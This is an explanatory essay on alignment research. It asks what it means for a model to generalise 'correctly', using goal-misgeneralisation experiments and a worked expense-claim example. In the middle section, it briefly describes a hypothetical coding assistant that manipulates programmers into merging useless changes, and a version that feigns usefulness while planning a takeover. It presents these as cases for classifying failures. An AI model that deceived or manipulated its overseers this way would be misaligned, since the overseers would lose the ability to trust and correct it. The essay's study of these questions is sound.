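# What "the model generalised correctly" means in arguments about AI alignment

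## Why do training examples not settle what a model should do next?

In machine learning, generalisation is what a trained model does on inputs that its training did not include. Much of the argument about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns generalisation, because developers can train a system only on situations they can collect or simulate, and people then use it in many others. People in this argument often say that a model "generalised correctly", or failed to, without saying what they measured it against, so two people can use the same phrase about the same behaviour and mean different things.

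A system's *capabilities* are what it can do, such as writing working software or planning a route. Its *alignment* is the fit between the goals it acts on and the goals its designers meant it to have. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines a model as capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. On this definition a model can have a capability that it does not use, so a very capable system may still act on the wrong goal. Optimists in this debate expect present training methods to give AIs motives that stay good as the AIs grow more capable, while pessimists do not.

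### What training does

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Researchers usually write θ for all the parameters together and f_θ(x) for the model's output on input x. Training means changing θ until the outputs score well. In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with the output the developers want, and a *loss* measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. The training algorithm repeatedly calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss and makes that change. In reinforcement learning, the developers supply no wanted outputs. Instead, the system acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the *reward*, and the algorithm changes the parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

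Training examples are drawn from a *training distribution*, P, which determines which input-output pairs occur and how often. Developers want the model f to have a low expected loss, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average of the loss ℓ over pairs (X, Y) from P. To estimate it, they hold out a random subset of the examples, train the model on the rest and score it on the held-out subset. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare a good held-out score to a contract that covers only the model's average performance on future data from P.

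*Distribution shift* is a difference between the kinds of situation a model encounters in training and those it encounters later. D'Amour and colleagues describe a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. Doctors had drawn surgical ink around the lesions they judged cancerous, and the network learned to rely heavily on the ink. Held-out photographs from the same collection also show the ink, so an ordinary test does not reveal this reliance. But when a clinic uses the network to help diagnose a lesion, nobody has drawn the ink yet.

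### Two parameter settings, one score

Shah and colleagues state the general problem formally. Let s(f_θ, D_train) be the score of a model with parameters θ on the training data. Suppose that two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on D_train, but f_θ₁ and f_θ₂ differ on later data, D_test. The score alone does not determine which one the developers get. That depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on *inductive bias*, a learning method's tendency to settle on some rules rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Shah and colleagues use the same notation to define goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent in a new setting but acts towards a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct.

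A very small model is enough to show this. Let the training examples be the first three terms of a sequence: 2, 4, 6. Let the model have two parameters, a and c, and compute the nth term as

f(n) = an + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3).

Training quickly brings a to 2, but the examples don't determine c. At n = 1, 2 and 3 one of the three brackets is zero, so the second term is also zero and every value of c fits the examples perfectly.

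| n | Training example | Output if c = 0 | Output if c = 1 | Output if c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | none | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| 5 | none | 10 | 34 | −14 |

The loss does not depend on c, so training never changes it. If c happens to start at 0.3, it stays there, and the model's fourth term is 9.8 by chance. If the developers add a small penalty to the loss that grows with c², as is common for all the parameters of a neural network, training pushes c to zero and the fourth term becomes 8. This preference for c = 0 is an inductive bias that comes from the developers' choice of method. A fourth example would fix c, but a larger model could have another term in its formula that is zero at all four points, and the examples would then not determine the fifth.

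Real networks have far more parameters than this, and they show the same freedom in practice. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Within each set, the models shared the same data and design and differed in little more than the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Their held-out scores were nearly equal. But in stress tests, which feed a model inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour, some did well and others badly. The skin-lesion network had a different fault. The ink predicted the diagnosis, so any model with the best possible held-out score had to use it. Among the stress-tested models, one with the wanted behaviour could match the held-out score of any other, so the training procedure could not distinguish it from the rest.

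D'Amour and colleagues call this condition *underspecification*. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines it more exactly, by how many ways a model can fit the training data and still make different predictions on data from another distribution. The paper adds that the usual training objective by definition does not determine performance on such data, because it measures errors only on data from the training distribution.

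### Grue, quus and the average over all targets

Philosophers met the same difficulty well before neural networks raised it. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. *Goodman's original definition of grue* reproduces the passage, in which the word applies to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is green, and therefore also grue. These observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t. No emerald has to change colour for all emeralds to be grue, because the ones examined before t could be green and the rest could have been blue all along.

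Goodman's puzzle is about which prediction the evidence supports. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised a stranger puzzle about which rule a person has been following. Imagine someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines a function, "quus", that equals x + y when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. The person's past answers fit both plus and quus. Asked for 68 + 57, they say 125, because they mean to use the same function as before. "But who is to say what function this was?" Kripke asks, in a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*.

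The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which 125 might be the correct answer to "68 + 57". Nobody disputes that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but whether it is the right answer also depends on which function the plus sign stood for, and Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the speaker settles that. The sceptic rejects the reply that the speaker was always disposed to say 125, because a disposition describes what someone will say, whereas a meaning has to fix what they ought to say. This objection applies rather well to trained models. A network's parameters determine what it will output for 68 + 57, which anyone can check by running it, but not whether that output is right. Kripke's own solution, which he credits to Wittgenstein, is to look at whether a speaker's answers agree with those of the surrounding community, which brings in something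 beyond the speaker's own past examples.

Machine learning has a mathematical relative of these puzzles, the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training set. Loosely, for any two algorithms there are "as many" possible targets on which the first does better as there are on which the second does. (A target is the true rule that connects inputs to outputs.)

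Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Each morning for three days, someone guesses whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier days went. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. An algorithm is a rule that gives a guess for each of the seven possible records so far (the empty record, two records of one day and four records of two days), so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms. For any one algorithm, each pattern of hits and misses, such as right, wrong, right, occurs in exactly one history, because each day's guess and whether it was right together determine that day's outcome. The algorithm therefore makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one, so its average error rate over the eight histories is 1/2. This is true both of the algorithm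 that expects tomorrow to resemble today and of the one that expects the opposite.

The theorem assumes that the average gives every possible target equal weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states that, under this assumption, the training data provide no evidence about the labels of unseen cases. It is therefore not surprising that every method does equally badly on those cases.

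Wolpert has never claimed that real problems are equally weighted, and in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) he says that equal weighting is a tool for proving results and that the theorems are no reason to adopt it. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution of problems. But Wolpert also thinks it too easy to reply that real problems are unevenly distributed, because unless someone can say how, the unevenness might just as well favour a rival method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of justification lies on whoever assumes equal weights. They keep a weaker result that needs no weights, which is that any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias.

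### Why learning works anyway

Machine learning plainly works, and none of this makes every continuation of 2, 4, 6 equally reasonable. There is also fairly good evidence about why machine learning works. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data are highly structured and that neural networks favour the same general sort of structure.

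Their measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of data. Almost all strings are complex in this sense. Fewer than two in a million strings of a given length have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. An average that weights all targets equally is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones. Real datasets compress well, and the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of many of them far below the length random labels would need.

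They then looked for a matching preference in the networks. One experiment used number sequences built from short formulas that combine 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 has the short formula 2 + 2 × i, counting positions from zero, while 2, 4, 6, 14 needs a longer one. The probability that the language model GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions of the model showed the preference more strongly. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of human text, which might explain the result, so the researchers also tested copies of the smaller GPT-2 with random parameters and no training. These too produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complex ones. In another test, a network designed for images learned to predict things like airline delays from tables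 of figures rearranged as pixels, although the tables have none of the spatial structure of a picture.

These results are a good answer to anyone who cites the no-free-lunch theorem to show that general-purpose learning cannot work. They shift the question to which targets a particular method favours and whether those are the targets it will encounter.

The mathematical guarantees that Goldblum and colleagues compute apply to new data from the same source as the training data, so they are less useful under distribution shift. The paper distinguishes a trained model's failure on shifted inputs from a method's inability to learn a problem at all. A preference for simplicity can also fail to narrow the candidates to one. D'Amour and colleagues used different seeds to train models with the same design, and presumably much the same preference for simplicity, but the models behaved differently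 in stress tests.

Simplicity also depends on the language used to measure it. Goodman defined a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" the contrived word. Kolmogorov complexity likewise depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language alters the measure by at most a constant, which hardly matters for a million data points but can matter a lot for three.

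Suppose a trained model continues 2, 4, 6 with 8. A teacher who had the even numbers in mind would mark this right. But if the three numbers were readings from an instrument and the fourth reading was 14, the model made a false prediction, even though it followed the simplest rule that fitted its data. The model and its training examples are the same in both cases, so calling the answer correct requires a standard that the examples alone do not supply.

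## What can "correct" mean when a model meets something new?

Suppose a company wants a model to approve or reject its employees' expense claims. It trains the model to reproduce an auditor's labels on 1,000 past claims, all for less than £5,000. The company's written policy forbids duplicates (second claims for the same expense), but the auditor approved all 40 of them. The auditor followed the policy on the other 960 claims.

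The model could learn many rules from these labels. Rule A copies the auditor, so it follows the policy except that it approves duplicates. Rule B follows the policy. Rule C follows the policy on claims up to £5,000 and approves everything above that. The company then gives the model 100 claims above £5,000, of which 70 are valid, 10 are duplicates and 20 break the policy in other ways. All three rules approve the valid claims, so they differ only on the remaining 30.

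| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's labels matched in training, out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 960 | 960 |
| Decision on the 10 large duplicates | approve | reject | approve |
| Decision on the 20 other invalid large claims | reject | reject | approve |
| Large claims right by the written policy, out of 100 | 90 | 100 | 70 |
| Large claims right by the auditor's habits, out of 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 |

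People who say a model generalised correctly may be applying any of at least six standards, and they seldom say which. The names used for these standards below are not established terms.

### Scores that come from training

On the *held-out standard*, correct means low error on fresh examples of the same kind as the training examples. Most of machine learning uses this standard. The company would apply it by keeping some of the small claims out of training and comparing the model's decisions on them with the auditor's. Rule A would score 100% and rules B and C about 96%. The test is easy to run and exact, but it involves no large claims, so it can't show what rule C does to them. It also treats the auditor's labels as the truth, so rule B's refusal to pay duplicates counts as an error.

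The *specification standard* applies the scoring rule from training in the new setting. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where their formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent's reward in the new environment to be low. One of their tests used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The program can award those points wherever the coin lies, so the agent's score on a rearranged level is clear. Langosco and colleagues call this reward the "intended objective", and Shah and colleagues likewise take the intended goal to be whatever the scoring function rewards. Equating the two does little harm in a game with one coin. But the expense model is rewarded for agreeing with an auditor who approves claims that the company's policy forbids, so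 here the reward differs from the intended goal.

It is also unclear what the reward would be for a large claim, because the auditor has never labelled one. If the auditor's old habits carry over, rule A scores 100. But someone who approves a second claim for a taxi fare may check a second claim for £20,000 more carefully, and then rule B does best. *Pop quiz*, a post about how researchers classify alignment failures, describes a similar problem with an imaginary coding assistant. In training, programmers check each change it proposes and merge the useful ones into their software, and the assistant earns a reward for every merge. After its release, it forces people to spend all day merging useless changes. If the reward was for code that a programmer judges useful, the assistant now scores very badly, but if it was for the programmer's decision to merge, it scores very well. The two always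 went together in training, so we can't tell from the training record which one was the reward.

The difficulty grows with the size of the shift. *Outer vs inner misalignment* observes that a reward for winning at Go applies equally well whether the opponent is a program or a person. But when a system moves from a simulation to the real world, or from one task to another, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even if human evaluators assign it. A commenter on *Pop quiz* objected that developers can often find out what the reward would have been by running the reward function or asking the people who gave the labels. That is true, and the company could show the auditor all 100 large claims. But the same commenter also pointed out that a reward the model never received had no effect on what it learned. The auditor's later answers can be used to grade the model, but they do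 not explain why it learned one rule rather than another.

### What the designers meant

On the *intention standard*, correct means doing what the designers meant, or what they would endorse if asked. Much of the alignment literature relies on this standard. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses it to define goal misgeneralisation, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) holds that generalisation is safe only if the system uses its capabilities for the designer's intended goal. If the company meant its written policy, rule B scores 100 on the large claims, A scores 90 and C scores 70. The training labels themselves can also count as wrong under the intention standard, but not under the held-out and specification standards.

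The two halves of the definition can give different answers. The company meant to forbid duplicates when it wrote the policy, but it might still side with the auditor if it learned that the 40 employees had claimed twice because the payment system lost their first claims. Rule B would then match what the company originally meant, but rule A would match what it would endorse now, at least for duplicates of that kind.

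A designer may also have no intention about a situation they have never considered, and writing their intentions down does not solve this. The AI developer Anthropic tested language models on conflicts between values, using a list of 3,307 values that its Claude models had expressed in use, which is far more detailed than the specifications developers write for their models. When two valid principles conflicted and the specification did not rank them, different models often resolved the conflict differently. In those cases, the specification gives no basis for judging one model correct.

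### Armstrong on extending values

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has built a research programme around this gap. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, illustrates it with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because this went with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for causing several deaths each. The primer calls this *model splintering*, where features that used to occur together no longer do, and it becomes unclear how to apply a concept that relied on all of them. *Concept extrapolation* extends the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.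 When the concept is a goal or a value, Armstrong calls this value extrapolation or, more recently, value generalisation.

Some concepts have one natural successor and others have several. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong gives energy as an example of a concept that carried over clearly into relativity. The everyday idea of a hot day has at least two successors, the physicist's temperature and the scientific study of how warmth feels. Armstrong does not think that human values have a "true essence" for an AI to find. He concludes that no theory guarantees a good extension of them or rules one out. He also accepts that judging whether an extension went well depends on values that themselves need extending.

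Armstrong's favourite success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. This is a hard case for the intention standard because, as he grants, the result seems to contradict what the phrase's writers intended, so by their intentions at the time it was a mistake. Whether they would have endorsed it after hearing the later arguments probably depends on how much we allow them to change their minds.

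The interviewer, Daniel Filan, put a version of Goodman's grue to Armstrong. Suppose someone wants a high bank balance. All the evidence so far also fits a wish for a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that grows every day, reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless the person's behaviour hints at one, as people do with predictions about the physical world. He admits that deciding which changes are relevant takes human judgement. Rule C tests that judgement. A sudden change at £5,000 looks like grue to someone who knows only the 1,000 labels. But companies do treat large claims differently, though usually more strictly.

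Armstrong proposes that an AI should notice when its concepts have splintered and produce several candidates for its goal. In one toy problem, every smiling face in the training images has the word "happy" on it and every other face has the word "sad". A system could learn to sort the images by face or by word. It can discover these two candidate goals from new, unlabelled images in which the face and the word disagree, and then ask a person which one to follow. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, using an agent that learns several hypotheses about its reward.

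The expense model could use the same method. The unlabelled large claims would show where rules A, B and C disagree, and two questions would be enough to choose between them, one about a large duplicate and one about a large claim that is invalid for some other reason. If both answers are "reject", the rule is B. The result depends on who answers, because an auditor with unchanged habits would approve the duplicate, and the model would end up with rule A.

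In *Value Generalisation 2: The Missing Hole in AIs' Abilities*, Armstrong distinguishes three ways a system might extend its values. Naive generalisation carries the existing categories forward unchanged. Guided generalisation relies on people to keep correcting the system. Explicit generalisation, his aim, would let a system extend its concepts robustly without that help. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) breaks the skill into three parts: recognising that a situation is new in a way that matters to the values, choosing the features that the decision should depend on, and deciding well.

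Armstrong described a plucked chicken to the model Claude 5 Fable as a small, pale, stupid fellow whom someone was holding by the neck, to show how much depends on the choice of features. The model concluded that the fellow was human. A commenter replied that people on the scene would have seen the chicken, while the model had only a few words. This objection seems fair, since a person who read the same description might well make the same mistake. Armstrong believes that present models lack the human ability to generalise, but he says his programme does not depend on this.

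In another exchange under the post, a reader asked how anyone could verify that such an AI was meeting its moral goals. Armstrong answered that, with a good theory of generalisation, developers could test and to some extent prove that the AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. He doesn't yet have that theory, and it would need its own account of what it means to extend values well.

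### The best-supported rule

Under the *pattern standard*, a model generalises correctly if it follows the rule that the training data best support, by some stated measure such as simplicity. Someone using this standard could say that 8 is the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, whatever rule the teacher had in mind. The word "misgeneralise" can suggest this standard even when the writer is using another, because it sounds as if the examples had only one proper continuation.

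One measure adds the bits needed to state a rule to the bits needed to identify the labels it gets wrong. Rule A needs few bits, because it is the policy with one clause removed and it gets no labels wrong. Rule B needs the clause on duplicates and then has 40 exceptions. Identifying those 40 claims among 1,000 takes log₂ C(1000, 40), or about 238 bits. Listing the exceptions as "the duplicates" would take fewer, but the result would be rule A again. Rule C has the same exceptions and an extra clause, so it needs the most bits. Rule A needs the fewest, so it is correct by this measure. A measure that allowed for human error and gave weight to the company's documents could favour rule B.

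The measure of support needs to be independent of the model under test. Suppose "best supported" means only "favoured by the learner's own inductive bias". Then whichever rule training produces, whether A or C, is correct, because the learner's bias favoured it on these data. Saying that the model generalised correctly would mean only that it did what it did. Kripke's sceptic made a similar complaint about appeals to a speaker's dispositions.

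An independent measure can still pick out a rule that nobody wants. Franklin and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. The simplest difference between the two sets is that one has white backgrounds and the other green, so the simplest rule sorts the pictures by background rather than by animal. In other cases, the training data fit both candidate rules equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not rewarded colour over shape, and the researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

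Armstrong gives a more worrying case in the AXRP interview. Designers use videos of happy people to teach an AI what they want more of. The goal that best fits this training is to produce more such videos, because the videos are what earned the reward. Making actual people happy fits slightly less well, though far better than any goal about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong believes that if designers can rule out the first goal, the next-best candidate will be close to the one they want, but he says he has not proved this.

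### True beliefs and lasting goals

On the *reality standard*, correct means that the model's beliefs are true and its plans work in the new setting. The great advantage of this standard is that people can check the model against the world. If the expense model treats two receipts as records of the same purchase when they come from different hotels, someone can find the mistake. *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard*, a contribution to a debate about whether AIs will share human preferences, states the standard's limit: "reality bites back for beliefs but not for preferences". Armstrong makes the same contrast. If an AI predicts the world better by tracking atoms, it can drop the concept "human" from its predictions and no observation will show that this was a mistake, but nobody wants it to drop humans from its values.

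A model that follows rule C may know that 30 of the large claims are invalid and still approve them all, without holding any false beliefs. If its aim is to please senior staff, who make most of the large claims, its plan may work very well. The reality standard can't rank the three rules until someone specifies what goal the plans should serve. Whether the approvals can be false depends on what the company means by "approve". If it means "this claim complies with the policy", the model makes 30 false statements, which the reality standard counts as errors. If it means "pay this claim", each approval is a decision, which is neither true nor false.

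A model meets the *persistence standard* if the goal or rule that governed its behaviour in training still governs it in new situations. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicts in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* that AI systems will come to work well in domains far beyond their training, but that their alignment will fail to generalise with their capabilities. This could mean that an AI has the right goal and then loses it, which would fail the persistence standard. It could also mean that the AI's goal only looked right because training never tested it, which would fail the intention standard but not the persistence standard.

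Rules A, B and C all pass the persistence standard, since each treats the large claims exactly as it always would have. The standard only requires that a goal last, so even a bad goal can pass. A model that learned rule A from the auditor, then switched to rule B after reading the policy, would fail, even though the company would be pleased with the change.

It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model meets this standard. Rules B and C give identical decisions on small claims, so a model that then approves every large claim may have followed rule C all along, or may have followed rule B and then changed. Shah and colleagues say that a goal is consistent with a model's behaviour if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, so several goals can fit the same training behaviour. *Outer vs inner misalignment* instead defines a policy's goals as internal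 representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with how the policy values those outcomes. If researchers could find such representations, they could check whether the same ones still guide the model on large claims. By the post's own account, this definition is less precise than a behavioural one.

| Standard | What the model has to match | Verdict on the three rules |
|---|---|---|
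| Held-out | The auditor's labels on fresh small claims | A about 100%, B and C about 96%; no verdict on large claims |
| Specification | The labels the auditor would give to large claims | A 100, B 90, C 80 if the auditor's habits carry over |
| Intention | What the company meant or would endorse | B 100, A 90, C 70 if it meant the written policy |
| Pattern | The best-supported rule, by a stated measure | A, if the measure is total length in bits |
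| Reality | The facts, and success at some given end | No ranking until someone supplies the end |
| Persistence | The rule that governed the model in training | A, B and C all pass |

### Wrong labels and missing coverage

Suppose the company chooses the intention standard and wants rule B. Its training data has two separate problems. Some labels are wrong, so rule A matches 40 more training labels than rule B does. The examples also do not cover large claims, so rules B and C tie. The next table shows how many labels each rule would match if the company changed the training data.

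| Training data | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small claims, auditor's labels | 1,000 | 960 | 960 |
| 1,000 small claims, labels corrected | 960 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Small and large claims, auditor's habits throughout | 1,100 | 1,050 | 1,040 |
| Small and large claims, all labels corrected | 1,050 | 1,100 | 1,070 |

Correcting the 40 labels puts rule B ahead of rule A but leaves it level with rule C. Adding the large claims with the auditor's usual labels separates B from C, but A is still ahead. Rule B is ahead of both only when both changes are made. More small claims from the same auditor would make the problem worse, because each new duplicate adds to rule A's lead. Wrong labels cause the same problem when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor.

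*Pop quiz* makes much the same distinction, between bad feedback on the actual training data and good feedback from which the model generalised poorly. Researchers often call these failures *outer* and *inner misalignment*. Developers can fix bad feedback by improving the feedback process, and poor generalisation by varying the training data or changing the method's inductive bias. If the auditor would have mislabelled large claims but never saw any in training, better instructions for labelling them would not change the model.

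The distinction still depends on what counts as good feedback. The post's author gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers two accounts of the coding assistant's behaviour. The second added only that the assistant had been planning to take over all along and had written useful code as a trick. A majority classed the first as outer misalignment, and almost all classed the second as inner. But the second account only adds detail to the first, so the first can't be clearly outer if the second is clearly inner. Feedback that rewards useful code was good in both cases if only the code matters, but bad in the second if feedback should also reward the right reasons.

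There is good evidence that including a few examples of a new situation in training can help a lot. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents that had always met the coin at the right-hand end of a level usually ignored it when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made them ignore it much less often. Earlier training can also affect which rule a model learns when its examples fit more than one. Anthropic trained two copies of a model on different written specifications, one of which explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things and the other by pro-American values. Both copies then trained on the same examples of cheese preferences, and each generalised to the value in its own specification. This suggests that studying the expenses policy first could help the company's model choose between rules B and C. However,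 the cheese examples fitted both values, so the experiment does not show whether the policy would outweigh 40 labels that contradict it.

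## When an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, did it generalise wrongly?

In the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, an agent playing CoinRun runs past the coin to the end of the level. It still avoids the lava and the monsters much as it did in training, and only its destination is wrong. Both main definitions of goal misgeneralisation require first deciding what the agent should have pursued, so the same run can count as a failure or a success depending on that decision.

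### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent that trains on a reward function R, which they call the intended objective, and then enters a changed environment. The agent undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward there because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′, its *behavioural objective*. "Appears to optimise" is the difficult part of this definition, because any series of movements perfectly achieves some goal, even if only the goal of making exactly those movements.

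To deal with this, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. On one explanation the system is an *agent* pursuing some goal. On the other it is a *device*, which follows a fixed policy without aiming at anything. Each explanation averages over many possibilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η(R) and η(d) are the probabilities the researchers give to each goal and each device before they see the trajectory. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it gets low reward in the new environment and if, on average over its trajectories there, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ).

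Suppose a system starts in the middle of a corridor of 21 cells, and each of the other 20 cells is equally likely to be its goal. An agent would walk straight to its goal and stop, while the only possible device would toss a fair coin at each step to choose left or right. If the system takes ten steps to the right, only an agent whose goal is the right-hand end would do the same, so p_agt is 1/20, or 0.05. The device would take those steps with probability (1/2)¹⁰, about 0.001. The system therefore looks like an agent, and if the reward was three cells to the left, this is goal misgeneralisation. But if the system steps right, left, right, left and so on, p_agt is zero because no agent would move that way whatever its goal, and the failure is a capability failure.

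Langosco and colleagues checked their formula in a small grid world where every accessible square was a possible goal. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a single route and got lost from a new starting point. They grant that the formula has limited practical use, because sensible prior probabilities are hard to choose and the calculations soon become intractable. In their game experiments, they watched what the agent did and proposed a goal that would explain it.

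Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning method. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want anything.

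In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first. During training, there was often a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they introduced a bot that visited the spheres in the worst possible order, the agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its own negative rewards. Researchers treat goal misgeneralisation as a separate danger mainly because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do much worse than an incompetent agent usually does.

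The definitions differ on how to classify an agent that can't recognise a coin unless a wall is next to it, and so heads for the wall. This is goal misgeneralisation under the formal definition of Langosco and colleagues, because the reward is low and the route looks purposeful. Shah and colleagues would call it that only if a little tuning would get the agent to the coin, and would otherwise call it a failure of capability.

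Both definitions combine several of the six standards. The model must do well in training, so it passes the held-out standard. Its new behaviour is then judged by the training reward, which is the specification standard, and that reward is taken to express what the designers meant, which is the intention standard. The agent must also be competent, a requirement that comes from the reality standard, since its plans have to work for some end. Neither definition uses the persistence standard. An agent that always ran right in training, and still does after the coin has moved, has kept its goal and so meets that standard.

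Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a stricter definition, which requires optimal behaviour where the others require competence. The agent must be optimal for the training objective U on every training distribution. On the new distributions, it must be optimal for some other objective Ũ and do very badly by U. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if both objectives have the same optimal policies on all the training distributions. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous and the training method could output any agent that is optimal in training, the method may produce an agent that pursues Ũ. This follows because the agent that pursues Ũ is itself optimal in training.

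The result depends mostly on the assumption that the method favours none of these agents over the others. Real methods have inductive biases that do favour some, so the result shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible but not how likely it is. Shah and colleagues concede that their own account also doesn't predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another.

### Coins, shields and "What's 6?"

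In the CoinRun training levels, the coin lay against a wall at the far right, and reaching it ended the level. For the tests, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. They counted it as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Agents from ten training runs with different random seeds behaved the same way.

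An agent that runs right will often touch the coin by accident, so the test needs a baseline. In a later paper on the same game, *CoinRun*, an ordinary agent was trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and then tested with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving past it.

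Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's two components had learned to favour different things rather than a single wrong goal, and that neither had learned to value the coin. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's preference for the wall, it would have stopped there or come back, but it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

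In Monster Gridworld, an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which earn nothing. If a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present for the first 25 steps, so a shield was nearly always worth having in training. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200 steps, though it still collected some apples. An agent trained on 100 steps had experienced the environment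 without monsters during training, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. The researchers had not changed the environment between training and test, so the distribution shift came from the agent's own success in destroying the monsters.

Their third experiment used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without further training. The prompt contained ten example dialogues in which a person asks a model to evaluate an expression such as j + o − 6. Every expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model in the examples asked for each value before answering. Shah and colleagues then gave Gopher new expressions with zero to three unknowns. It handled those with one or three correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after being told that 6 was 6. Shah and colleagues describe the goal it pursued as asking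 the user at least one question before answering.

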